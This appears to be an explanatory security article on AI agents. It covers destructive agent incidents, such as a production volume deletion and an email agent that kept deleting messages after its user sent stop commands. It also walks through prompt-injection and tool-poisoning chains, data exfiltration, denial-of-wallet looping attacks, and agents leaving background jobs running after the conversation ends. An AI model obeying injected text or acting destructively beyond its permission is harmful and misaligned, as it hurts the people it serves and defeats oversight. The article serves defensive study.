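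Railway has since changed the API so that deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours, and it also delays deleting their backups. This would have made the PocketOS call reversible, whatever the agent was trying to do. The change doesn't cover tables deleted from inside a live database, as another customer accidentally did. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two cases "very different scenarios". The PocketOS agent had deleted a piece of infrastructure, for which Railway kept a snapshot.

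In this case, the agent improvised a fix and its first destructive call succeeded, with no loop or attacker involved. A retry limit, error counter or spending cap would not have triggered, and nine seconds is too short for a person to notice and intervene. A gateway for MCP calls would also have missed it, because the agent contacted Railway directly with a credential it had found.

The billing agent has a fixed set of four tools and can still pay a customer twice. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, with short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, but goes too far in claiming that an agent there can't go rogue. The same post also gives more modest and sounder advice, which is to limit each token to the access its task needs and to make destructive actions slow and easy to undo.

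### An inbox and a lost instruction

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She had told it to ask before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking and continued while she sent stop commands from her phone. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* quotes her account of running to the computer that hosted the agent "like I was defusing a bomb". Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*.

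The size of the loss is unclear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted" to delete them.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. She believes the real inbox, unlike the toy one, was large enough to trigger compaction, which shortened the conversation and left out her instruction to ask first. This is her explanation, not the finding of a published investigation, but it fits how agents work, because a model has no memory beyond the text sent to it. A check in ordinary code, such as a delete tool that waits for the user's approval, would still have worked after compaction.

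At PocketOS, one call did all the damage, so stopping the agent afterwards would have saved nothing. Yue's agent worked through the inbox message by message, and stopping it sooner would have protected more email. Her stop commands did not work because they depended on the model obeying them, but shutting the agent down on its host machine stopped it.

A control that checks for failed or identical calls could also have missed this run, because an agent emptying a mailbox can succeed every time and name a different message in each call. A limit on deletions, say 20 before a person has to approve more, would have capped the loss without any check on whether each deletion was a mistake.

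### How many such cases are there?

The most-cited count of AI incidents comes from Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Cyera sells products for securing AI agents, so it benefits if companies find these numbers alarming.

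The published breakdown doesn't fit either total. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218. The largest of them, real-world damage, divides as follows:

| Type of damage | Incidents |
|---|---:|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 |
| Disruption of services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption of records or results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

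The category of 59 cases covers weak access controls and agents that got around restrictions, though some had no clear impact, according to the article. In one, an agent moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between two of the user's own wallets without permission. That is a serious overreach, but much easier to reverse than deleting a database.

Some incidents may also appear more than once. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate runaway loops that each produced a $47,000 bill. These seem at least as likely to be one story retold with different details as three different incidents.

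They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More agents in use would produce more accidents even if each agent were no more dangerous, and press attention would bring more of them to light. But companies have good reasons to keep such accidents quiet. The figure of 188 is best read as a rough count of public reports. We can't use it to estimate the chance that a particular agent will do damage, because nobody counted the agents that did no damage.

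## How does injected text lead an agent from one action to the next?

Injected text can lead an agent through a series of actions because each tool result gives the model the information it needs for the next call. The attacker's instructions stay in the context throughout, so the attacker doesn't have to intervene after planting them.

### From one note to five actions

Suppose an employee asks the billing agent to check invoice 4471, and an attacker posing as a customer has put instructions in the checkout note. If the model follows them, the run could go like this:

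| Step | What the agent does | What makes the step possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the note | Calls `read_invoice` for 4471, as the employee asked | Customers can write text that the agent will read |
| 2. Adopts the instruction | Treats the note as part of its task | The note is in the same context as the employee's request |
| 3. Collects other records | Calls `read_invoice` for other customers | The agent may read any invoice, and the number 4471 suggests 4470 and 4472 |
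| 4. Sends them out | Calls `send_email` with an outside address | The records are now in the context, and the note supplies the address |
| 5. Deletes traces | Calls `delete_record` for 4471, which removes the note | The agent has a deletion tool and already knows the number |

At first, the attacker can only write a note. By step 2, they can influence a model that has four tools. Step 3 puts other customers' records into the model's context, where the attacker still can't read them, and step 4 sends those records to the attacker.

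*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), points out that each tool result can change what the agent intends to do, while its permissions stay the same. After reading the note, the billing agent has the same access to customer records as before, but now uses it for the attacker.

The attacker doesn't need to study the billing agent in advance, as attackers usually do before a conventional break-in. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that injected text can leave this work to the model, which already has the list of tools in its context and can look up what else is available. The paper also explains that safety training may not interrupt the sequence, because an attacker needs a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's trained refusals, only if the model would normally refuse the action. The billing agent may not refuse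 to read an invoice or send an email, since both are part of its job.

Brodt and colleagues also cite programmer Simon Willison's three conditions for stealing data through an agent. The agent must read untrusted text, have access to private data and be able to communicate externally. The billing agent meets all three with two tools, because `read_invoice` returns both the attacker's note and other customers' records, and `send_email` can send those records out. Without `send_email`, the agent could still collect the records but would have no obvious way to get them to the attacker.

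Deleting the invoice in step 5 removes the note from the billing system, but the gateway's log of the calls and the email the attacker received still exist. The employee may not look at either, and the agent's final message could report only that the payment has been checked, which would be true.

Such a chain can also continue beyond the first agent. Brodt and colleagues describe Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024. It caused AI email assistants to copy the malicious text into outgoing messages, where other assistants would read it. In an October 2024 demonstration, instructions planted in ChatGPT's long-term memory made the chatbot fetch new commands from a web page that the attacker could update.

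Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026 and divided each into up to seven stages, from entry to final harm. At least 21 reached four or more stages, while those from 2023 reached only two or three. Many of the 36 were researchers' demonstrations, and the team chose prominent cases, so the counts show how far attacks can go but don't measure how often they happen.

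### Where the text enters

An attacker can inject instructions through the content a tool retrieves, other parts of the tool's result, or the tool's description. Putting instructions in the description is called tool poisoning.

| Entry point | Who can write it | When the model receives it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content | Anyone whose text the agent may read | When a tool fetches the content | The note on invoice 4471 |
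| Tool result | Whoever controls the tool server | After a call to that server | A false error that tells the agent to take further steps |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes or alters the tool | Before work on the task begins | Instructions in the description of a currency converter |

The first two overlap, because the invoice note arrives inside the result of `read_invoice`. They differ in how much the attacker controls. A customer can write one field of a legitimate server's reply, while someone who controls the server can write the whole reply and change it from call to call, for example to keep the agent retrying.

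A poisoned tool description gives the attacker a more lasting way to reach the model than a malicious invoice does. Staff might never open the invoice, but the model receives the description in every conversation that offers the tool. The text that explains a tool's arguments can carry instructions too.

This attack works only if someone connects the agent to the attacker's server. Developers install MCP servers from public registries, as they do other software packages, and SiliconANGLE reports that attackers have published altered copies on several registries. A harmless tool can also become malicious if its publisher changes the description after people have installed it.

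### Harm from a tool that nobody calls

A poisoned tool description can cause harm even if the agent never calls that tool. The model needs the descriptions of all available tools to choose one, so it receives the currency converter's description even if it doesn't choose the converter. That description may contain instructions about `send_email`.

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit tool poisoning. In its experiments, the description of a tool the model never called led it to call a different, legitimate tool with greater powers. For instance, a user might ask to read a file, and the agent would instead use an ordinary file-writing tool to overwrite a security key. A log of the run would show the harmful call to the trusted tool but no call to the malicious one.

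Li and colleagues built a system that wrote and improved such descriptions automatically. One language model proposed a description, a second tested whether it redirected an agent, and a third checked whether it looked suspicious. They tested the results in 548 cases, counting a success when the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. The success rate reached 84.2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 48.2% for descriptions written by hand.

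GPT-3.5 is very old, so that figure is weak evidence about current agents. The team also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step reasoning on and off. The attack succeeded in 28.8% of cases with reasoning off and 69.9% with it on. More reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model, perhaps because it also helps the model carry out the instructions it has been given.

### Permissions used for someone else's purpose

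Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker who wrote the invoice note has no right to read other customers' records, but the billing agent does. When the agent reads them for the attacker, every permission check passes, because the checks test whether the agent may read invoices and send emails.

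Gaire and colleagues describe a related problem in MCP, where access that should only allow reading leads to a write. The invoice note is an example if reading it causes the agent to issue a refund.

Help Net Security describes a security assessment in which Mandiant's testers exploited this kind of authority in a company's internal AI assistant. The assistant managed the company's code repositories and the automated systems that build and release its software. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the outside account.

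The company's network rules allowed this because they approved the whole GitHub domain, which hosted both the company's account and the testers' account. The token then let the assistant write to the testers' account. A rule that approved particular accounts or repositories would have caught the upload.

The testers spoke to the assistant directly, so this was not an indirect injection. An injected instruction could achieve the same result with the same access if the model followed it. However, an outsider would have had to plant the story and the token in something the assistant read, which might have been harder.

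Mandiant describes another test in the March 2026 edition of its report, and this one did use planted text. The testers used a flaw in an application's access controls to put a malicious prompt in another user's profile. The agent then emailed private data to the testers every time that user logged in. The flaw only let the testers edit a profile, but the agent's own permissions let it access the data and email it.

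These findings do not seem isolated. Jurgen Kutscher, who leads Mandiant's consulting business, told Infosecurity Magazine (*AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*) that in several tests his team tricked employees to get initial access, then used each target company's own approved AI systems to steal the data.

### Tool poisoning in twelve setups

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether the framework, the code that connects a model to its tools, would catch a poisoned tool description. They ran the tests in July and presented the results in November. They used eleven frameworks: LangChain, Pydantic AI, CrewAI, Agno, LlamaIndex, AG2, Semantic Kernel, Haystack, Google ADK, smolagents and DSPy. A twelfth setup used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

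Each test connected an agent to two servers and gave it a harmless request. A legitimate server offered tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious server supplied the poisoned text. The agent's working folder contained a fake secret, and a separate server recorded any attempt to send data to the attacker's address. The 12 setups, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios made 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 produced a usable result.

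The attack succeeded in 2,113 of these, or 22.9%. The researchers counted a success if their recording server received a request, or if the agent made a tool call that matched the attack, such as one containing the attacker's address or reading the planted file. The successes were not all equally serious:

| Strongest evidence of success | Runs | Share of usable results |
|---|---:|---:|
| The secret reached the attacker's address | 255 | 2.8% |
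| A request reached the address without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a matching call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 14.9% |

So the headline figure of 22.9% isn't a rate of data theft, but 2.8% probably underestimates what a real attacker could achieve. In 1,067 of the runs in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing onward. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in that call.

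None of the frameworks inspected descriptions for malicious instructions. Eight of them, along with the setup that had no framework, had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence:

- AG2 had a rate of 4.6%, because the part of it that runs tools rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.
- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%. It refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied the name of an honest tool.
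- smolagents had the highest rate, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as pieces of Python code, and the researchers think that safety training on ordinary tool definitions may not carry over to this format.

Individual models varied more across setups than these averages suggest. For a typical model, the gap between the best and worst of the nine similar setups was about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. So the choice of framework can matter a good deal for a particular model, even though no framework was reliably safer across all models.

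The choice of model mattered much more:

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Large 3, 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
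| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic's have improved with each generation, but Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Large 2. Models can also recognise an attack and still follow it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the text was a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

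The low rates at the top of the table apply to a fixed set of attacks based on published techniques. Some models may have been trained on similar attacks, and nobody reworded the attacks that failed, as a real attacker could.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about tool poisoning and related weaknesses to four organisations, all of which declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. Microsoft's reasons were that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. This is a fair point about servers on the user's own machine, because a malicious program there could steal files without the model's help. It is weaker for remote servers, because a remote currency converter, for example, has no direct access to a company's invoices, but a poisoned tool description could get the billing agent to send them.

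The researchers wrote a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

### Leaks that leave the task intact

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the agent does what the user asked, then makes one more call. A poisoned description tells it to record the finished task with the attacker's logging tool. The record contains the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, the server's reply and the agent's answer.

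For the billing agent, the employee's refund would go through correctly, and the attacker would receive a copy of the invoice. The attacker doesn't need access to the billing server, because the agent reads the invoice there and copies it into the log.

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, using 555 user requests. They connected the models to five MCP servers, for GitHub, the mapping service Mapbox, PayPal, stock-market data and web browsing. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the logging tool right after its last legitimate call and before answering the user. They scored the accuracy of the leaked information separately.

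Of the 20 pairs of model and server, 18 produced valid tool calls. In these, the attack succeeded 62.6% to 100% of the time, and the four items in the successful logs were 77% to 96% accurate. In the other two pairs, GPT-5 scored 0% only because its tool calls had the wrong format, which isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

The attack usually had little effect on the user's task. In 16 of the 18 pairs, the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points. The exceptions were both GPT-5, whose completion rate fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 points on Mapbox. A user might have noticed those drops, but in most pairs they could not have detected the attack from the quality of the work.

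The wording of the description made a large difference. With GPT-4o on GitHub, a bare instruction to use the logging tool succeeded at most 12.4% of the time, while the best full version succeeded 66.8% of the time. Three defences tested in the same setting still let more than 55% of attacks through.

All four models were old by the time this study appeared, and newer ones may do better. The type of attack also matters. GPT-OSS-120B, which was in both autumn studies, failed in 38.1% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests but in 85% to 95% of the tests in this study, depending on the server. One likely reason is that sending a secret file to an unknown address looks suspicious, while many legitimate systems write a log after a task. Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios also included several weak attacks, which lowered the average.

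Hu and colleagues reproduced the leak in two products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were single demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate for either product.

### How current models fare

According to Brodt and colleagues, indirect prompt injection dates from February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues used poisoned web pages to make Microsoft's Bing Chat leak data. Models have become much harder to attack since then, but every model in the large public tests of 2026 still failed sometimes.

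The biggest of these tests was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

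Unlike many real attackers, the contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. But they had only one place to put their text and couldn't adapt it during a run. Each scenario also had a single harmful goal, so the results don't show how often an agent would complete a longer sequence like the five steps on invoice 4471.

More recent models have since taken a Gray Swan test that allows up to 15 attempts at each attack. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* give these results from July:

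| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

An outside company designed the test, but Anthropic published the comparison, which favours its own models. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this kind of benchmark. It also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is for Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own billing agent with Opus 5 can't assume the same protection.

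A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If all attempts had the same independent chance, about 38% of attacks would succeed within 15 tries (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and is much weaker against others. An attacker who finds an attack it resists poorly can expect to succeed more often than average.

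TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. Luna did worst in the Gray Swan test, but in OpenAI's tests it had the lowest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models on hidden attacks, at 2.94%. A company choosing a model for its agent therefore shouldn't put much weight on any one of these rankings.

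Even a very robust model can take the first steps of an escalating sequence. The software company Reco put an instruction in a note on a sales record and asked an agent running Claude Fable 5 to draft a follow-up message. The operator had told the model to treat such notes as data and never follow them. The agent still followed the instruction, looked up a different company's deals, and presented the search to the user as a helpful check. The search was a permitted, read-only call, yet it put another customer's information into the model's context. This is one case from a vendor's own testing, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

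## How do attackers make an agent loop on purpose?

Attackers make an agent loop by supplying text that makes its task look unfinished. If a tool result shows an error, a missing step or a job still in progress, making another call is often sensible. An attacker who controls that result can return a similar one after every call.

Attackers can use prompt injection to cause a retry loop. Each call can be harmless, so the damage comes from the number of calls and the cost of running the model each time. Security researchers call this a denial-of-wallet attack, after denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system so that other people can't use it.

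### Four ways to prolong a task

Suppose the billing agent can also call a currency converter run by an outside company. An attacker might control the converter's server, or might only be able to write the note on invoice 4471.

| Method | What the model receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A result that requests the same tool | An invoice note telling the agent to read the invoice again | Every reading returns the same note |
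| A false temporary error | A timeout from the converter, which never tried to do the conversion | The model retries, as it would after a real timeout |
| Progress that never completes | A message that the converter has finished one step and needs another call for the next | The model continues because the answer seems close |
| Output that stays in the context | Pages of unnecessary exchange rates | Every later step costs more |

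Someone who runs the server can adapt each reply to what the agent has just done, whereas the customer's note never changes. The model can't check whether an error is real, because the server is its only source of information about whether the call worked. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a study of spending controls, includes this method in its tests, replacing up to four calls per task with invented timeouts. A compromised payment server could cause repeated refunds in the same way.

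Long output doesn't cause more calls by itself, so attackers combine it with one of the other methods.

### Early attempts

In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested a self-invoking tool on ChatGPT. The tool's result included an instruction to call the tool again, and the chatbot followed it. According to Embrace The Red's *LLM Apps*, the blog post about the test, this posed little threat to ChatGPT's users because the loop stopped after about ten calls, the user could stop it sooner, and OpenAI would pay for the computing since users paid a flat subscription. The post describes automated systems that read untrusted data in the background as a greater concern.

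Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, adds that OpenAI had already considered this threat. The limit of ten calls was an effective bound.

In a later, larger study, *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to the end of the user's request, telling the agent to ignore its task and repeat its last action. They tested this in 144 simulated cases, with a language model standing in for the tools. The share of tasks the agent failed to complete rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

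The researchers also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for spreadsheet files. When the attack was in the user's request, it succeeded 90% of the time on the Gmail agent and 85% on the spreadsheet agent. When it was in an email or file the agent read, those rates fell to 20% and 0%. Emails that tried to cause a single wrong action did better, succeeding 60% of the time on the Gmail agent. So a bare command to repeat something was a weak form of indirect injection even against 2024 models. The 2026 attacks instead give the model a plausible reason to continue.

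### A procedure with one more step

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned ordinary MCP servers into malicious ones by changing only their text and the rule for when they return the answer. The attack works like this:

1. The tool's description tells the model to include a step number and a long list of numbers in each call.
2. If the list is complete, the server returns a progress message and requests the next step.
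3. If the model shortens the list, the server returns an error and requests the same step again.
4. After the last step, the server returns the real answer.

The list is useless, but the model has to write it out every time, and model providers usually charge more for output than for input. An automated search reworded the messages until they worked well on the target model.

The researchers tested six models on 464 questions from two collections. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, whose average output rose 658-fold, from 87 to 57,255 tokens per question. The paper calls this an increase in cost per query, but it counts output tokens, not dollars. ByteDance's Seed-32B had the smallest increase, about 66-fold. It wrote more than Mistral Large under attack, 85,037 tokens, but its normal answers were also much longer, so the ratio depends heavily on how brief a model's normal answers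 are.

The attack needed only about six tool calls per question, each with around 10,000 tokens or more of output. No two successful steps were identical, because the step number changed. The attack also slowed ordinary work on the same hardware to about half its normal speed, which other users would have noticed.

These tests used a simulator in which each question needed a single tool. Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried nearly the same procedure on a full installation of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. They put the instructions in a skill, a package that users install to teach the agent a new task. The table compares normal requests with the most demanding version of the attack, at list prices:

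| Model | Normal input tokens | Input tokens under attack | Increase | Cost per request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4× | $0.02 to $0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1× | $0.19 to $1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9× | $0.01 to $0.02 |

OpenClaw can run code, so the models could write short scripts to produce the lists, and Gemini never wrote more than about 1,300 tokens per request. The extra cost came mainly from reprocessing the growing conversation at each step. These increases are far below 658 times, partly because they measure input and partly because OpenClaw's standard instructions already make a normal request long. They are a better guide to what a deployed agent might cost, although they come from one product and three models.

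An attack tuned on one model may also work poorly on another. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool that raised token use on GLM-4.6 to 32.4 times the normal level, counting each output token as five input tokens. Without further tuning, the tool raised token use on four other models to an average of 2.7 times the normal level.

### A truthful tool that keeps the agent waiting

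A tool can keep an agent looping without returning anything false. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a customer on a company that sells access to an agent for a fixed subscription. The customer pays the same however long the agent runs, while the company pays for the model. The customer supplies both an extra tool and a request that makes the agent use it.

In one test, the user asked the agent to create a chat channel, post a message, and, before stopping, confirm that the staff directory had finished updating. The extra status tool accurately reported how many updates remained. When no new updates arrived, the agent checked the status once and made five calls in total. When updates kept arriving, it made 42 calls, 8.4 times as many, including 38 to the status tool.

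The agent stopped there because it reached a limit of 40 turns. In a similar test with a limit of 200, calls rose from five to 200, a 40-fold increase. These ratios depend partly on the limit the researchers chose, so they don't show how long the agent would have continued without one. The largest increase was in a different test environment, where Claude Sonnet 5 went from 29 requests to more than 2,700. But in tests of office work, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four main models, with an average increase of about fourfold, compared with 19-fold for Qwen3.8-27B.

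The tool and the request had little effect separately. With the original request alone, the agent never called the status tool. With both but no new updates, it checked once and finished. When the updates stopped after the tenth, the agent made 37 calls and then finished normally.

This makes the attack hard to find by inspecting the tool. Five scanners flagged none of the 22 tools tested, and the best of four research methods flagged six. Changing what the tool checks helped more. When it checked only whether the directory had caught up with the first version it saw, the agent stopped after 22 calls, even though newer updates were still waiting.

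The researchers simulated the constant updates and chose which tasks to report, so the results show that these loops can happen but not how often they would happen in a real company. An employee could also cause the same loop without an attacker by asking the billing agent to wait until every payment has settled, if new payments keep arriving.

### Why the final answer can still be correct

The attacks in *Breaking Agents* counted as successful when the agent failed its task, so a user would probably have noticed them. Newer attacks can let the agent complete its task. The malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens* passes on the real answer at the end, and in *OverServe* the agent creates the channel before the waiting begins. Every *OverServe* run passed the checks for the original task, which tested whether the channel existed but not how many calls the agent had made.

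Zhou and colleagues found that the agent running Llama 3.3 70B followed the long procedure and still answered correctly on 96.2% of the questions in one collection. With an honest server, it answered 98.1% correctly. The gap was wider for most other models, reaching 19 percentage points, but some of those misses may be runs in which the agent answered correctly without following the procedure.

The team also asked the model to review its own behaviour and gave the full record of each run to two safety classifiers. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The classifiers look for harmful content, and a list of numbers isn't harmful. To detect these attacks, someone has to compare the amount of work the agent does with what the task normally needs.

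Dong and Lu point out that an attack can be noticed even when the agent's answer is correct. In one run, Gemini made nine extra model calls and took almost a minute longer than usual. A chat window might show the repeated tool calls, but a terminal that displays only short progress messages would hide them. In a scheduled job, they might go unnoticed until somebody read the logs or the bill. In its most demanding test, Claude never returned the expected answer. Checking the answer would have caught that failure, but only after the agent had spent five times the usual amount.

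### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

Because the agent resends the conversation, each tool result costs money again on every later turn. Suppose the first call contains *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* more. The first call has an input of *P*, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and so on. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over *N* model calls as:

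*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

The second part comes from adding 0 + 1 + 2 and so on up to *N* − 1. It contains *N*², so it dominates when the loop is long. Suppose the billing agent starts with 2,000 tokens, the currency converter returns 1,000 tokens each time, and the model costs $3 per million input tokens. Leaving out the model's own output, the bill would be:

| Model calls | Input on the last call | Total input | Cost |
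|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | $0.20 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 | $0.69 |
| 40 | 41,000 | 860,000 | $2.58 |
| 80 | 81,000 | 3,320,000 | $9.96 |

Going from 40 calls to 80 almost quadruples the cost because the model processes all the earlier results again on each call. By the 80th call, it has processed the first result 79 times. An attacker can also raise the cost by making each result longer. If the converter returned 10,000 tokens each time, 40 calls would cost about $23.64.

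Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 80 calls would cost about $1.21 instead of $9.96, though the cost would still grow faster than the number of calls. In the *OverServe* tests, total tokens rose to 8.7 times the normal level, but to only an estimated 1.6 times when repeated context is counted once. The growth also slows if the agent shortens the conversation, and it can't continue once the conversation fills the context window.

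*Persistent Billable State* tested such attacks on six families of models in 243 runs, including some normal ones for comparison. In the most extreme run, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. The ratio was so large partly because each session began with a trigger of just 2 to 10 tokens. Among 69 attack sessions with listed prices, the median cost was about $0.72 and the highest was $3.40, while none of the nine normal sessions cost more than $0.025. One such attack would hardly matter to a company, but a thousand at the highest price would cost $3,400.

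The attack sometimes worked much better when it built up gradually. When the tool returned long results from the start, Llama 3.3 70B stopped within two turns in all nine runs, and total input averaged about 23 times that of the first call. When the results started short and grew later, the average was 386 times. Other versions changed the format of the results or spread the loop across several tools, which makes the loop harder to recognise from any one tool's calls.

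Deleting old results would prevent much of this growth, but the agent may need them. Using models from two providers, the researchers compared keeping every result in full, deleting old results, and replacing them with short summaries. Keeping everything raised costs by 21% to 36%. On tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent completed 2 of 12 with each provider when old results were deleted, and 10 and 11 of 12 when they were summarized. Summaries saved money and kept most of the information the agent needed.

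### Nine days of replies

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week study in which 20 invited researchers looked for weaknesses in OpenClaw agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, tried four times to trap two of them, Ash and Flux, in a loop through ordinary conversation.

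The first attempt failed. The researcher asked Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes and stopped.

For the second attempt, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file, so that each check would create a new change. Ash started two background programs that ran outside the conversation with no stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed problems including wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but it left the two existing programs running and offered to build a larger version.

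In the third attempt, Ash and Flux discussed their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. After about six minutes of confusion, Flux ended the conversation without help.

On the fourth attempt, the researcher started a loop by telling each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Without being asked, they designed a system for coordinating agents. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

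The nine-day conversation used about sixty thousand tokens, roughly as many as one question used in *Beyond Max Tokens*, so a loop's duration is a poor guide to its token use. It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a loop exists. The researchers got the idea from an earlier exchange that alarmed the agents' owner so much that the owner shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

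The background jobs may be the more serious result. A limit on the agent's turns would not have stopped Ash's two programs, because they could run without further model calls. Ending the conversation would not have removed them or Flux's scheduled job. Someone would have had to find each job on the machine and shut it down.

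## How does a gateway decide which calls and sequences to allow?

A gateway compares each tool call with rules that people wrote in advance. It can check some rules, such as a $200 limit on refunds, by looking at the call alone. For others, it needs a record of what the agent has already done, because several calls that are each permitted can together amount to theft.

### One refund, check by check

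In the earlier example, an employee asked the billing agent to refund a duplicate $60 payment on invoice 4471. A gateway with a full set of checks would handle that refund in this order:

1. The gateway identifies the employee and the agent from a token that the company's login system has signed.
2. The agent asks for the list of tools, and the gateway leaves out any that this employee's agent may never call.
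3. The model requests `issue_refund`. The gateway checks the form of the arguments and rejects a missing invoice number or an amount of "sixty".
4. The gateway applies its rules to the values, such as whether $60 is within the limit.
5. If a rule requires approval, the gateway holds the call until a person agrees.
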